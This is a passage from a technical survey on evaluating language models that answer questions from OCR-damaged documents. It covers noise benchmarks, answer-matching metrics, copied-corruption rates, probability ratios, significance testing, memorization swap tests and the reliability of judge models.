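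Nguyen and Zang compared the judge with human readers of English, Vietnamese and Chinese. When they sorted single errors by severity, the top tenth contained 81% to 92% as much damage as the readers' own top tenth. They also collected pairs of transcriptions that CER and semCER ranked differently. Readers of English agreed with semCER on 71% of these pairs and readers of Chinese on 78%. A version of CER that ignores case, spacing and punctuation did worse in English (58%) and Chinese (60%) and equally well in Vietnamese. But this simpler measure matched readers' ratings of whole transcriptions at least as well as semCER did, so Nguyen and Zang recommend semCER mainly for finding the worst individual errors.

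They did not test whether semCER predicts failures in question answering. It probably does so only partly, because a severe error can be irrelevant to the question. Misreading "Marsh" as "March" in the page's second sentence, for example, does not affect the answer to "Who surveyed the harbour in 1874?" An evaluator should record the CER of the page, the CER of the answer span and the severity of the edits inside that span.

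The choice of OCR software affects severity too. Nguyen and Zang found that general vision-language models turned words into other real words, such as "has" for "had", far more often than random letter errors would. Older OCR programs did so at close to the random rate and produced more non-words, such as "bv" for "by". Damaged copies made only with an older program will therefore contain too few real-word errors, which can't be detected from spelling alone.

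### Giving the reader the right page

The evaluator gives the reader model the page that contains the answer, so that the retriever's misses do not affect the reader model's score. The whole page is better than a retrieved chunk (a short section of text) because typos break words into more tokens, so a chunk with a fixed number of tokens may end before the answer. The evaluator also has to confirm that the OCR output still contains the relevant sentence, because no reader model can find a sentence that the software dropped.

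OHRBench measures retrieval, reading and the whole system separately. It contains 1,261 PDF files with 8,561 pages, taken from textbooks, legal documents, financial reports, newspapers, manuals, academic papers and administrative documents in English and Chinese. Zhang and colleagues converted the pages to text with commercial software, and annotators corrected the result. GPT-4o then wrote questions from the corrected text. Plain text supplies the evidence for 41.5% of the questions, tables for 27.8%, formulas for 14.9% and charts for 9.0%, while 8.1% require joining paragraphs in the right reading order. The answers average 3.5 tokens in length.

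For the retrieval score, Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the evidence appeared in the two best-matching chunks. For the reading score, they gave the model the source page and measured the overlap between its answer and the reference answer. For the end-to-end score, the model answered from the retrieved chunks. The scores below are on a scale of 0 to 100 and are averages across two retrievers and two small reader models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B.

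| Source of the text | Edit distance | Retrieval | Reading the right page | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected text | 0 | 70.0 | 43.9 | 36.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.18 | 59.2 | 37.5 | 31.1 |
| MinerU | 0.24 | 50.1 | 36.7 | 30.0 |
| GOT | 0.27 | 45.4 | 27.8 | 24.6 |
| Marker | 0.28 | 56.6 | 35.9 | 29.5 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 0.28 | 55.8 | 35.8 | 29.6 |

Even with corrected text, replacing the right page with retrieved chunks lowers the score by 7.8 points, and an evaluator who saw only the end-to-end score might blame the reader model for that loss. With the right page supplied, switching from corrected text to the best OCR output lowers the score by 6.4 points. Edit distance predicts these results poorly. GOT and Marker have almost the same edit distance, but the reader models score 8.1 points higher with Marker's text.

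The type of evidence explains some of the differences. On chart questions, the reading score falls from 47.0 with corrected text to 9.7 with MinerU, which cannot extract data from charts. The reader model never received the chart data, so the drop reflects missing evidence rather than ignored evidence. Qwen2.5-VL-72B does better than MinerU on charts but worse on reading order, where its text yields a score of 11.6, compared with 29.5 for MinerU's.

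Zhang and colleagues also compared semantic noise, made with the distorted images described above, with formatting noise. To create formatting noise, they changed 10%, 30% or 60% of the eligible items in the corrected text by adding bold or italic markers, false headings, line breaks and table lines, or by writing formulas differently. Because edit distance had proved unreliable, they measured damage by the share of questions whose evidence no longer closely matched the clean text. As semantic noise raised this share from zero to more than 60%, most retrievers and reader models lost nearly half their performance. Formatting noise had little effect on questions about plain text or reading order. On tables, formulas and charts, it lowered retrieval performance by at most 12.7% and reading performance by at most 9.1%.

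The end-to-end results depended on the reader model as well. Semantic noise lowered the score for every combination of retriever and reader. Formatting noise barely changed the end-to-end scores of the two small readers, although it made retrieval much worse. The larger Qwen2-72B still answered well despite formatting noise when given the right page, but its end-to-end score fell because that score depended more on retrieval. A developer who tested only the small readers end to end could wrongly conclude that formatting noise does not harm retrieval.

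These scores don't distinguish between a model ignoring the evidence and a model copying corrupted text. A question counts as affected if its evidence passage has changed enough, even when the answer span is intact. This may be one reason about half of Qwen2-7B's correct answers in one comparison came from questions with damaged evidence. Since the benchmark includes the corrected text and the answers, an evaluator could align them with the OCR output and label each answer as intact, damaged or missing.

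The questions are also somewhat artificial. When Zhang and colleagues rewrote 100 of them by hand, the score with corrected text fell from 27.2 to 23.2, but the three OCR systems they checked kept the same ranking.

### Good character scores with poor answers

Sun and colleagues looked for documents that cause trouble in practice instead of simulating damage. They sampled 10,000 documents from company workflows and found that a small number of difficult types caused a disproportionate share of the failures. Their benchmark, InduOCRBench, has 3,402 pages and covers eleven difficult types: watermarked pages, busy backgrounds, very high resolution, handwriting, historical books, multiple columns, tables that cross pages, very wide pages, very long pages, visual styles that carry meaning, and varied fonts.

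The output of every OCR system went into the same pipeline, where a retriever and a second ranking model chose ten passages and GPT-5 answered from them. On documents with varied fonts, the average OCR accuracy was 97.2% and the answer accuracy was 97.5%. The two differed more in other categories. On tables that crossed pages, OCR accuracy was only 40.7%, but 63.8% of the answers were correct, presumably because many questions needed only a part of the table that had survived. For visual styles, the character scores were good but the answers were poor, as described earlier.

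Part of that gap comes from the way the test was built. Sun and colleagues wrote the questions about visual styles by hand to refer to features such as underlined words or red annotations, while GPT-5 wrote the questions for most other types. A model often can't answer a question about formatting from text without its formatting, however well the software has recognised the letters. The result still matters for contracts, where crossing out a number changes its legal meaning, but it doesn't apply to every document with bold text.

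Sun and colleagues estimated where errors arose by comparing the loss of evidence from the retrieved passages with the loss of correct answers. With the strongest OCR system, very wide pages lost 21.8 points of evidence and 20.2 points of answer accuracy, which suggests that retrieval was the main problem. Pages with several columns lost 19.6 points of evidence and 32.0 points of accuracy, so the reader probably had trouble even with some of the evidence that was retrieved. This comparison is less conclusive than giving the reader the correct page, which they did not do, because a passage can contain the evidence but lack the heading or neighbouring row needed to understand it. The exact size of the losses is also uncertain, because Sun and colleagues report 100% answer accuracy with perfect text in one comparison and 89.76% in another.

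### Can noise improve the answers?

Wu and colleagues claim that some noise helps language models. Their benchmark, NoiserBench, covers seven types of noise, and they call three of them beneficial: off-topic documents, links or code mixed into the text, and strings of random words. The four harmful types are false statements, relevant documents that don't contain the answer, spelling errors, and questions with false premises.

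The main comparison used Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. Random words raised average accuracy by 3.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Qwen, while spelling errors lowered it by about 2.6 points for both. The random words were extra text and did not alter the evidence, so the gains from adding them give no reason to think that damaged letters help.

In a test of eight models on one question set, adding random words to otherwise clean input raised average accuracy from 72.2% to 79.7%. Most of that increase came from Llama 2 13B, which rose from 29.3% to 72.3%. The other seven models gained about 2.4 points on average. Those seven all scored 76% or more on clean documents, so Llama 2 13B may have been failing to follow the answer format rather than failing to read. Wu and colleagues suggest that the added words lead to more standard answer formats, although their manual check found only a small difference.

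The small average drop in scores from spelling errors is misleading too. On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require unstated intermediate steps, accuracy fell by 9.8 points for Llama and 12.4 for Qwen. On Natural Questions, where most questions are about single facts, Llama's score rose slightly and Qwen's fell by 1.4 points. Wu and colleagues describe the condition as the correct document plus spelling noise, which may mean that a clean copy of the document was still in the prompt. If so, the small losses are weak evidence of how well the models read damaged text.

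NoiserBench also uses multiple-choice questions. The options are the correct answer, two false answers and "Uncertain", all spelled normally. This makes scoring simple, but a model that would have written "E1ias Thombury" can pick "Elias Thornbury" from the list and receive full marks, so the benchmark can't detect when a model would copy corrupted text into its answer.

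## Scoring answers against the clean and the corrupted text

When a model writes its own answer instead of choosing from a list, evaluators usually compare the answer only with the correct one. This can show that "E1ias Thombury" is wrong, but not that the model copied it from the page.

### Exact match, containment and word overlap

Exact match gives an answer 1 if it equals the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. Scoring programs usually normalise both strings first by lowercasing them and removing punctuation, articles and extra spaces. Exact match still penalises harmless extra words, so "Captain Elias Thornbury" scores 0. A model that answers in full sentences can therefore score near 0 even when many of its answers contain the reference answer. In tests by Piryani and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.3 out of 100 on exact match with clean English text, but 59.3 on containment.

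Containment gives 1 if the reference answer appears anywhere in the model's answer. Piryani and colleagues call this measure "Contains", and Cho and colleagues call it accuracy. It ignores extra words even when they matter. If the reference answer is "Elias Thornbury", then "Either Elias Thornbury or Robert Marsh" and "It was not Elias Thornbury" both score 1. A program that searches for characters rather than whole words will also find "5 mg" inside "15 mg".

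Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If P is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, used this score to study how five models handle damaged prompts. In some analyses, they counted a model as having recovered from the damage if its answer had an F1 of at least 0.5. They left the answer spans intact, so the model had no damaged answer to copy. If a span were damaged and the model copied "Elias Thombury" from it, the answer would still meet the threshold, because one of its two words is right.

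Garg and Beck also checked whether the clean and damaged prompts produced exactly the same output. This comparison needs no reference answer, but it counts a repeated mistake as a success and a harmless rewording as a failure.

### Edit distance and BERTScore

Edit distance is the Levenshtein distance used to compute CER, applied here to the answer. "E1ias Thombury" is 3 edits from "Elias Thornbury", which has 15 characters. Lee and colleagues turn the distance into a similarity by dividing it by the length of the longer string and subtracting the result from 1, which gives 1 − 3/15 = 0.80 here.

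The table compares six answers. The edit counts include differences in capitals and spaces.

| Answer | Exact match | Containment | Token F1 | Edits from "Elias Thornbury" | Edits from "E1ias Thombury" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Elias Thornbury" | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 3 |
| "Captain Elias Thornbury" | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 8 | 11 |
| "E1ias Thombury" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| "Elias Thombury" | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
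| "Elias Thompson" | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 6 | 5 |
| "Robert Marsh" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 14 |

When the reference answer is "Elias Thornbury", exact match, containment and token F1 all give 0 to both "E1ias Thombury" and "Robert Marsh", although the first is a damaged form of the right name and the second is another man. Edit distance separates them, but it puts "Captain Elias Thornbury" further from the reference than "Elias Thompson", because it counts every letter of the harmless title as an edit. An evaluator can avoid this by comparing the reference with the part of the answer that matches it best.

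Like CER, edit distance doesn't measure how serious an error is. "1814" differs from "1874" by one edit in four characters, which gives a similarity of 0.75. "E1ias Thombury" has a similar score, 0.80, although only the name looks damaged.

BERTScore compares meanings instead of spellings. A language model converts each token of the answer and the reference into a vector that depends on the surrounding words. BERTScore then pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text and averages the similarities. It suits long answers worded differently from the reference. According to *BERTScore* (2019), the paper that introduced it, the score works well with synonyms and changes of word order but has difficulty detecting factual errors.

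This is a serious drawback when the answers are names, dates and amounts. *DEMETR* (2022) measured how sensitive translation metrics are to different errors. On its scale, BERTScore's sensitivity was 0.044 for a wrong number and 0.33 for putting the whole sentence in lower case. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) also found that BERTScore did not penalise some changed numbers, including dates and times. *FinNuE* (2025) traces the problem to the matching step. If one sentence reports growth of 4% and the other 40%, the method pairs "4" with "40" as similar tokens, and every other word matches perfectly.

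A copied OCR error lowers BERTScore even less when the answer is long. If a model writes "The harbour was surveyed in 1874 by Captain E1ias Thombury", only the tokens of the name differ from a correct sentence, so the average token similarity stays high. BERTScore was similarly insensitive in the French results of Piryani and colleagues, where Qwen2.5 7B lost 21.6% of its containment score on OCR text but only 1.5% of its BERTScore.

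### Comparing each answer with both strings

A better method may be to compare each answer with both the clean and the corrupted text, as in the last two columns of the table. The answer "E1ias Thombury" is 3 edits from the clean name and 0 from the corrupted one, so it reproduces the damage exactly. An evaluator who keeps both strings can detect this automatically.

Assigning each answer to the nearer string can misclassify wrong corrections. "Elias Thompson" is 5 edits from the corrupted name and 6 from the clean one, so this rule would count it as a copy. The same problem occurs with a real receipt in the study by Anvari. The date was 7/6/2016, the OCR software produced "7/0z018", and Qwen2.5 7B answered "7/02/2018", which is 3 edits from each string. Edit distance alone can't reveal that the model turned visible damage into a believable wrong date.

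A more reliable rule looks for the strings themselves, in this order:

1. If the answer contains the clean string, count it as the intended value. If it also contains the corrupted string, check whether the model was flagging the damage.
2. If it contains only the corrupted string, count it as a full copy.
3. If it contains neither string but includes a word found only in the corrupted one, such as "Thombury", count it as a partial copy.
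4. Otherwise, count it as a refusal or another error. For an error, search the page for the answer, which separates "Robert Marsh" from "Elias Thompson".

The main result is then

copied-corruption rate = full copies / questions with a damaged answer span

The evaluator should report partial copies beside this rate. The denominator should exclude questions with intact answer spans, because they give the model no corrupted answer to copy, and including them would lower the rate.

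Suppose two models each give the right name for 60 of 100 damaged answers. The first copies the whole corrupted string in 25 cases, copies part of it in 5 and makes other errors in 10. The second makes 4 full copies, 2 partial copies and 34 other errors, most of them plausible but wrong names. Containment is 60% for both, while the copied-corruption rates are 25% and 4%. The second model may still be more dangerous, because users have less reason to suspect a plausible name than a corrupted string. A lower copied-corruption rate is therefore an improvement only if other errors haven't increased.

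Lee and colleagues used a similar comparison for transcription. They labelled a word "rewritten" if it matched the original spelling, "close" if it was within two edits of the altered spelling, "moderate" if it was further away but shared at least half its characters, and "wrong" if it resembled neither spelling. The two-edit allowance suits transcription, where OCR systems often get a letter or two wrong, but it is too generous for short answers. "Elias" is only one edit from "E1ias", which is one reason to look for the clean string first. In a separate test where the model read one highlighted word, most of the "wrong" outputs were other prominent words from the same page, so the last step includes a search of the page.

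For literal transcription, the labels change: a full copy is correct, and the clean string is an unrequested correction.

### Where the comparison goes wrong

Models often repair one part of a string and copy another. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of vision-language models reading historical Uruguayan documents, found that Qwen 3.6 corrected the misspelling "avejas" but kept "permamentes". The answer "Elias Thombury" also combines a repair with a copied error. The strict copied-corruption rate excludes such answers, while a rate that includes partial copies counts one retained error the same as a complete copy. For long answers, the evaluator can also record how many of the damaged words the model reproduced.

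A correct answer may also fail to match the reference. "Thornbury, Elias" and "Capt. E. Thornbury" fail a containment check but name the right man. A list of accepted forms solves most such cases, and Garg and Beck similarly took the highest F1 over all available phrasings of the answer. Damage that produces a legitimate spelling is harder to handle. If OCR software drops the u from "labour", a model that answers "labor" may have copied the error or defaulted to American spelling. The evaluator should remove such items when building the test.

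Misread labels in a form can cause a similar error. In Anvari's scoring, a value earns credit only if its label matches when capitals and decorative punctuation are ignored. "LoT #" therefore matches "LOT #", but a correct value under the misread label "CONDTTION OF SHIMENT" would score the same as a missing value.

Normalisation can also hide the corruption being tested. Deleting punctuation turns "5.0 mg" into "50 mg", so a correct dose and a corrupted one would match. Ignoring spaces makes "Thornbury" and "Thorn bury" identical. Before the test, the evaluator should normalise the clean and corrupted strings and check that they still differ. For numbers, keeping the decimal point and comparing parsed values and units is safer.

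Short numbers can also match by accident. If the page has "1814" in place of 1874, an answer of "1814" is probably a copy, but the model might have taken it from another sentence or misremembered the date. A model that knew the other three digits and guessed the third at random would produce "1814" one time in ten. The chance of producing a corrupted name like "E1ias Thombury" by accident is negligible.

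To estimate how many matches are accidental, the evaluator can compare the answers from the clean-page run with the corrupted strings, which the model did not see in that run. If 3 of 100 answers match, about 3 percentage points of the copied-corruption rate may be accidental. This check can't explain every match, so text errors that leave a valid number still need their own row in the results.

### The generation probability ratio

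All the scores so far depend on the finished answer, which may stay the same while the model becomes much less certain. The generation probability ratio (GPR) measures that change. Cho and colleagues define it as

GPR = p(a | d′, q) / p(a | d, q)

Here a is the correct answer, q the question, d the clean document and d′ the noisy one. The equation puts the probability for the noisy document in the numerator. The paper's explanation in words reverses the two probabilities, but its statement that values below 1 indicate harm agrees with the equation.

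Suppose a tokenizer splits "Elias Thornbury" into three tokens, and the noisy page is damaged only outside the name. Multiplying the three tokens' probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer.

| Token | Probability with clean page | Probability with noisy page | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Elias" | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| "Thorn" | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| "bury" | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Whole answer | 0.838 | 0.524 | 0.63 |

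The whole answer has lost more than a third of its probability, mostly at the first token, where the model chooses a name. Each correct token still has more than half the probability at its step, so greedy decoding still produces "Elias Thornbury". A ratio below 1 shows that the answer has become less likely, but the model may still give it.

A small drop in probability can also change an answer. If the probability of "Elias" falls from 0.51 to 0.49 while "Robert" rises to 0.51, the model switches to the wrong man, even though the ratio for "Elias" is 0.96. Cho and colleagues found that lower ratios went with more wrong answers, so the ratio is informative on average. But their attack success rates are not error rates, because they count ratios below 1 rather than wrong answers.

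Answer length also affects the ratio. If every token keeps 95% of its probability, a three-token answer has a ratio of 0.86 and a ten-token answer 0.60. To compare answers of different lengths, the evaluator can take the Lth root of the ratio, where L is the number of tokens. For the Thornbury example, the unrounded ratio is 0.625, and its cube root is about 0.855. Averages over many questions should use the logarithms of the ratios. Otherwise, if one answer's probability halves and another's doubles, the average ratio is 1.25, which falsely suggests an improvement.

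The wording of the answer also affects the score. A model that is likely to begin with "The surveyor was" gives "Elias" a low probability as the first word, even when it has read the page correctly. Evaluators should therefore prompt for the name alone and start scoring at the position where the model would write it.

GPR requires token probabilities, including those for an answer the evaluator supplies. Anyone who runs an open model can compute these, but a service that returns only text doesn't provide them. A service that lists only the most likely tokens at each step may omit the correct token when damage to the text has made it unlikely.

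### Testing whether the drop is real

Suppose an evaluator asks 200 questions about clean and damaged pages and scores each answer as right or wrong. The invented results are:

| | Right on damaged page | Wrong on damaged page |
|---|---|---|
| Right on clean page | 144 | 36 |
| Wrong on clean page | 6 | 14 |

The model gets 180 questions right on the clean pages and 150 on the damaged ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 75%. The 15-point drop equals (36 − 6) / 200.

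McNemar's test uses only the questions whose result changed. If damage had no effect, a change from right to wrong would be as likely as the reverse, and the 42 changes should split about evenly. With b losses and c gains, the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (36 − 6)² / (36 + 6) = 900 / 42 = 21.4

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If damage had no effect, a value of 21.4 or more would occur about four times in a million.

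Published evaluations use slightly different versions of this test. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, a continuity correction that would reduce 21.4 to 20.0. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), an evaluation of a Yiddish language model, uses the exact version, which treats each change as a fair coin toss and calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

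The choice between the uncorrected formula and the exact test matters when few answers change. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 items, where one method corrects 8 of the other's errors and introduces 1 of its own. The 35-point difference comes from only nine items. The uncorrected formula gives a probability of about 0.02, and the exact test gives about 0.04. An evaluator should use the exact test for small evaluations.

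The size of a drop doesn't show whether it is statistically significant. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) compared two models on German questions with incomplete context and found a gap of 14.3 points, nearly as large as the drop above. The exact test gave a p-value of 0.39, so chance could easily have produced the gap. A confidence interval makes the uncertainty easier to see. In the invented test, the standard error of the drop is about 3.1 points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 9 to 21 points.

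The losses and gains are also worth reporting separately, as *Correction and Corruption* (2026) does for changes in model output. In the invented test, damage turned 36 of 180 right answers wrong (20%) and 6 of 20 wrong answers right (30%). A model with the same two rates but only 60% accuracy on clean pages would lose 12 points and gain 12, so its score would stay the same even though damage had turned a fifth of its right answers wrong.

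Gains on the corrupted text may reflect lucky guesses or a model that was undecided between two answers. They don't usually mean that the damage helped, since it adds no information about the answer. To estimate this instability, the evaluator can rerun the clean pages with a trivial change, such as an extra blank line, and count how many answers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

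McNemar's test doesn't distinguish between types of failure. The 36 lost answers might be copied names, wrong corrections or refusals, so they still need the labels described above. The test can also compare how often two models copy corrupted strings from the same pages, with "copied" and "did not copy" replacing "right" and "wrong".

All these calculations assume that the questions are independent, but questions about the same page often aren't. The French part of MultiOCR-QA has about six questions per paragraph, and one badly scanned paragraph can spoil several answers. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) adjusts its sample-size estimates to account for such clusters. A simple alternative is to draw whole pages at random, with replacement, recalculate the drop, and repeat this a few thousand times to see how much the drop varies. Damaging the same page several times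 also creates clusters, so three damaged copies of each of 200 pages give 600 pairs of answers but only 200 independent pages.

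## Testing whether the answer came from the document

When a model given a damaged page answers "Elias Thornbury", comparing strings can't show whether it reconstructed the name from the page or reproduced it from its training data. To find out, an evaluator can remove the page, change the name on it, write pages about invented people, or have a second model check the answer against the page. These methods are listed roughly in order of increasing effort.

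### Asking without the document

The evaluator asks every question with no page attached and sets aside those the model answers correctly. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly this way, and gets the same 40 right whether the pages are clean or damaged. It scores 95% with clean pages and 70% with damaged ones, a drop of 25 percentage points. But on the 60 questions it can't answer from memory, it goes from 55 right (92%) to 30 right (50%), a drop of about 42 points.

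To filter out questions that a model can answer from memory, an evaluator has to test that same model without the document. FACTS Parametric, a set of short factual questions in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, contains only questions that five strong open models all failed to answer without a search tool. Gemini 3 Pro still answered 76.4% of them from memory, GPT-5 55.7% and Claude 4.5 Opus 30.5%. An evaluator who relied on the five open models would have wrongly assumed that none of these questions could be answered from memory.

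A refusal does not prove that the model can't answer the question. GPT-5 mini declined 67.6% of the same questions but was right on about half of those it attempted, so it may have been able to answer some of the ones it declined. The evaluator should therefore ask for a best guess and sample several answers. If a model gives the right name in 30% of attempts, one attempt will usually miss it, but ten attempts will produce it at least once 97% of the time. When the answer is a date or number, some correct answers will be lucky guesses.

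A variation removes only the passage that contains the answer and leaves the other documents in the prompt. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did this for 1,234 Greek questions and told the model to say so if the documents lacked the answer. Their base model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, refused only 1.2% of the time. Otherwise, it may have answered from memory or picked something from the wrong passage.

### Swapping the answer on the page

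The swapped control, in which "Sarah Whitlock" replaces "Elias Thornbury" throughout the page, requires questions that the model can answer from memory.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) automated this test in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. Their software finds questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place, and replaces the answer throughout the document with another of the same type. In their example, the altered page states that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. The model still answers "Germany" when asked whom the United States fought in the First World War.

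They keep only the questions that the model answered correctly from the original page, and calculate the memorization ratio:

M = original / (original + substitute)

Here "original" is the number of answers that give the old value, and "substitute" is the number that give the new value. The table shows invented results for two models on 100 swapped pages. The noisy copies are damaged only outside the answer.

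| Model and page | Original | Substitute | Other | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, clean | 20 | 70 | 10 | 22% |
| Model A, noisy | 40 | 50 | 10 | 44% |
| Model B, clean | 20 | 70 | 10 | 22% |
| Model B, noisy | 20 | 25 | 55 | 44% |

Noise doubles the ratio for both models, but only Model A answers from memory more often. Model B gives the original answer no more often than before, but has become worse at reading the page. The ratio doesn't show this difference because it leaves out the other answers, so an evaluator should report all three counts.

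The "other" answers also need checking by hand. Longpre and colleagues read 40 of them from their same-type swaps. Nearly half were inventions that appeared nowhere in the passage, but eight were the original or substitute answer in a different form, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros", which exact match had missed.

A low ratio can also mislead. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that it may only mean the model never knew the original answer. A model that has never heard of Thornbury can't recall his name, so its ratio will be close to zero however badly it reads the document. The test should therefore use questions the model has already answered without the document.

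The substitute must also be plausible. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a date or number with a name, their model gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions similar to its training data. Even a substitute of the right type may clash with the rest of the page. For example, a caption that still mentions "the Thornbury survey" gives good reason to doubt that Sarah Whitlock carried it out. Human readers chose the expected answer in 82% of the same-type swaps that Longpre and colleagues checked, compared with 91% of the original passages, so even a careful reader would not score 100%.

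Published ratios vary widely. In the 2021 experiments, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, on questions whose answers had appeared in its training set. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports ratios below 3.6% on one question set and below 8.5% on another, for a model trained with several passages per question. These models are too old and too specialised for their results to be a guide to current ones. But in both studies, models relied more on memory when their passages were less likely to contain the answer. Badly damaged documents might have a similar effect.

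When the answer itself is damaged, swapping can also separate repair from recall, as in the earlier example of "5arah Whit1ock".

### Inventing the facts

An evaluator can also write a page about an invented harbour and captain, so that the model can't have learned the answer in training. *The FACTS Leaderboard* notes that a question is certain to require a search only if the answer is missing from the model's training data. It does not try to guarantee this for its real-world questions, because training data and cutoff dates differ between models. Invented facts avoid this problem, at least until someone publishes the test and a later model trains on it. A program that generates new names and dates for each run prevents that.

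The evaluator should still run the questions without the document, because some invented answers are easy to guess. A model has about one chance in a hundred of guessing the correct year in the nineteenth century, but one in two of guessing whether a lighthouse stood north or south of the harbour.

The names should be new combinations of ordinary names. Nobody could confidently repair a damaged made-up surname, so a test full of them would understate how well the model repairs real documents.

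Tests with invented pages measure how well a model reads when it has no remembered answer to use instead of the page. A model could do well on them and still ignore a page that contradicts something it learned in training, so they do not replace the swap test.

### Checking each claim with a judge model

A long answer may contain a dozen claims, some from the document and others from the model's training. Evaluators often have a second language model, called a judge, compare each claim with the document. A claim that came from training will still pass if the document also states it.

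FACTS Grounding uses judges to check whether the document supports a response. In the most detailed instructions that Jacovi and colleagues tested, the judge labels each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of support, and quotes the relevant passage. If a single claim is unsupported, the judge marks the whole response inaccurate. Each judge's score is the percentage of responses it marks accurate, and the benchmark averages the judges' scores.

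Scores depend on both the judge model and its instructions. GPT-4o passed 98% of the responses that people had marked inaccurate when given one short prompt, but only 32% with sentence-by-sentence labels. For the top model in the benchmark's first version, final scores on the public questions ranged from 77.4% with GPT-4o as the judge to 86.4% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The benchmark uses more than one judge because models rated their own responses about 3% higher on average than those of other models.

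The second version uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. *The FACTS Leaderboard* compares them with human ratings of 320 responses and reports a macro-F1 of about 65 out of 100 for each. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for identifying accurate responses and one for identifying inaccurate ones. The published rates work out to these counts:

| Judge | Inaccurate responses caught | Accurate responses rejected | Agreement with people |
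|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 | 42 of 252 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 | 69 of 252 | 71.6% |
| A judge that passes everything | 0 of 68 | 0 of 252 | 78.8% |

A judge that passed every response would agree with people more often than either model did, because most of the responses were accurate. Simple agreement is therefore a poor way to choose a judge.

These errors also shrink the measured differences between models. If the error rates in the table held for every model, a model with 90% accurate responses would score about 74% and one with 80% would score about 71%, so a 10-point difference in accuracy would appear as a difference of less than 4 points.

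### Human labels and trained detectors

Other benchmarks use human labels. In RAGTruth, a 2024 collection by Niu and colleagues, annotators mark the parts of a model's answer that the source text contradicts or does not support. Developers can use these labels to test a judge or to train a detector, usually a smaller model that estimates whether a passage supports a claim.

*AtomCite* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares F1 scores for detecting unsupported content in RAGTruth's 2,700 test answers. Qwen2.5 7B scored 49.5 when asked only for a verdict, and 71.2 when the AtomCite system took it through the check in stages. Detectors trained on RAGTruth's training data scored between 79.2 and 83.9. That training probably gives them an advantage they would not have on other documents.

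Judges score much lower on FaithBench, another human-labelled set. The best published result that Qian and colleagues cite is GPT-4 Turbo's balanced accuracy of 57.7%, where guessing would give 50%. A good score on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a judge will work on a different kind of document, so an evaluator should compare the judge's verdicts with human verdicts on a sample of the documents under test.

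### Scoring correctness and faithfulness separately

Kirouane and Petrocheilos gave their reader models 3,712 answerable questions about Greek Wikipedia. Each prompt contained 8 to 40 passages, always including the one with the answer. A judge model scored the answers separately for correctness and faithfulness.

The base model was correct in 29.4% of cases and faithful in 25.2%. Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute the difference to answers the model recalled from memory instead of reading in the document. If the two figures cover the same answers, at least 4.2% were correct but not faithful. The share could be as high as 29.4%, because the totals don't show how many answers were both correct and faithful. Some of these answers may not have come from memory, since one unsupported detail makes an otherwise correct answer unfaithful.

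After further training on Greek examples, including answers with citations, the model was correct in 66.9% of cases and faithful in 84.5%. Faithfulness now exceeded correctness, so at least 17.6% of the answers were faithful but wrong, perhaps because the model took a fact from the wrong passage. Reporting how many answers were correct and faithful, correct but unfaithful, wrong but faithful, or wrong and unfaithful would be more informative than reporting two totals.

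Kirouane and Petrocheilos also checked the judge itself. Some of the training examples taught the model to refuse when the passages lacked the answer, and a judge marked 20.4% of these refusals as mistaken. They then gave the same judge refusals for questions whose source passage they had removed, so every refusal was right. The judge still marked 23.5% of them as mistaken. Most of the apparent mistakes in the training refusals therefore came from the judge, and the researchers estimate that at most about 5% of those refusals were really mistaken.

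An evaluator can use such planted examples to correct a judge's results. If the judge flags a share f of good answers, a share t of bad answers and a share r of all the answers in the test, then

estimated share of bad answers = (r − f) / (t − f)

If a judge flags 20% of good answers, 80% of bad ones, and 30% of a model's answers overall, the model's estimated failure rate is (0.30 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20), or about 17%, rather than 30%.

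The model that judged the Greek answers came from the same family as the model that wrote the questions and reference answers, so it may have given familiar wording higher scores. Kirouane and Petrocheilos consider the faithfulness score less prone to this problem because the judge compares each answer with the passages, not with a model-written reference.

### Using a judge to search for failures

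A judge can also help choose the questions. In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) tested three OpenAI models as assistants that answer questions about meeting transcripts. A planning model chooses what kind of reasoning to test, such as remembering who said what. A second model reads the transcript and writes natural questions of that kind. The judge rates each answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and completeness, and an answer fails if either rating is 3 or lower. The planner uses the ratings to choose what to test next. The judge isn't given the planner's reasons, because they could bias its ratings.

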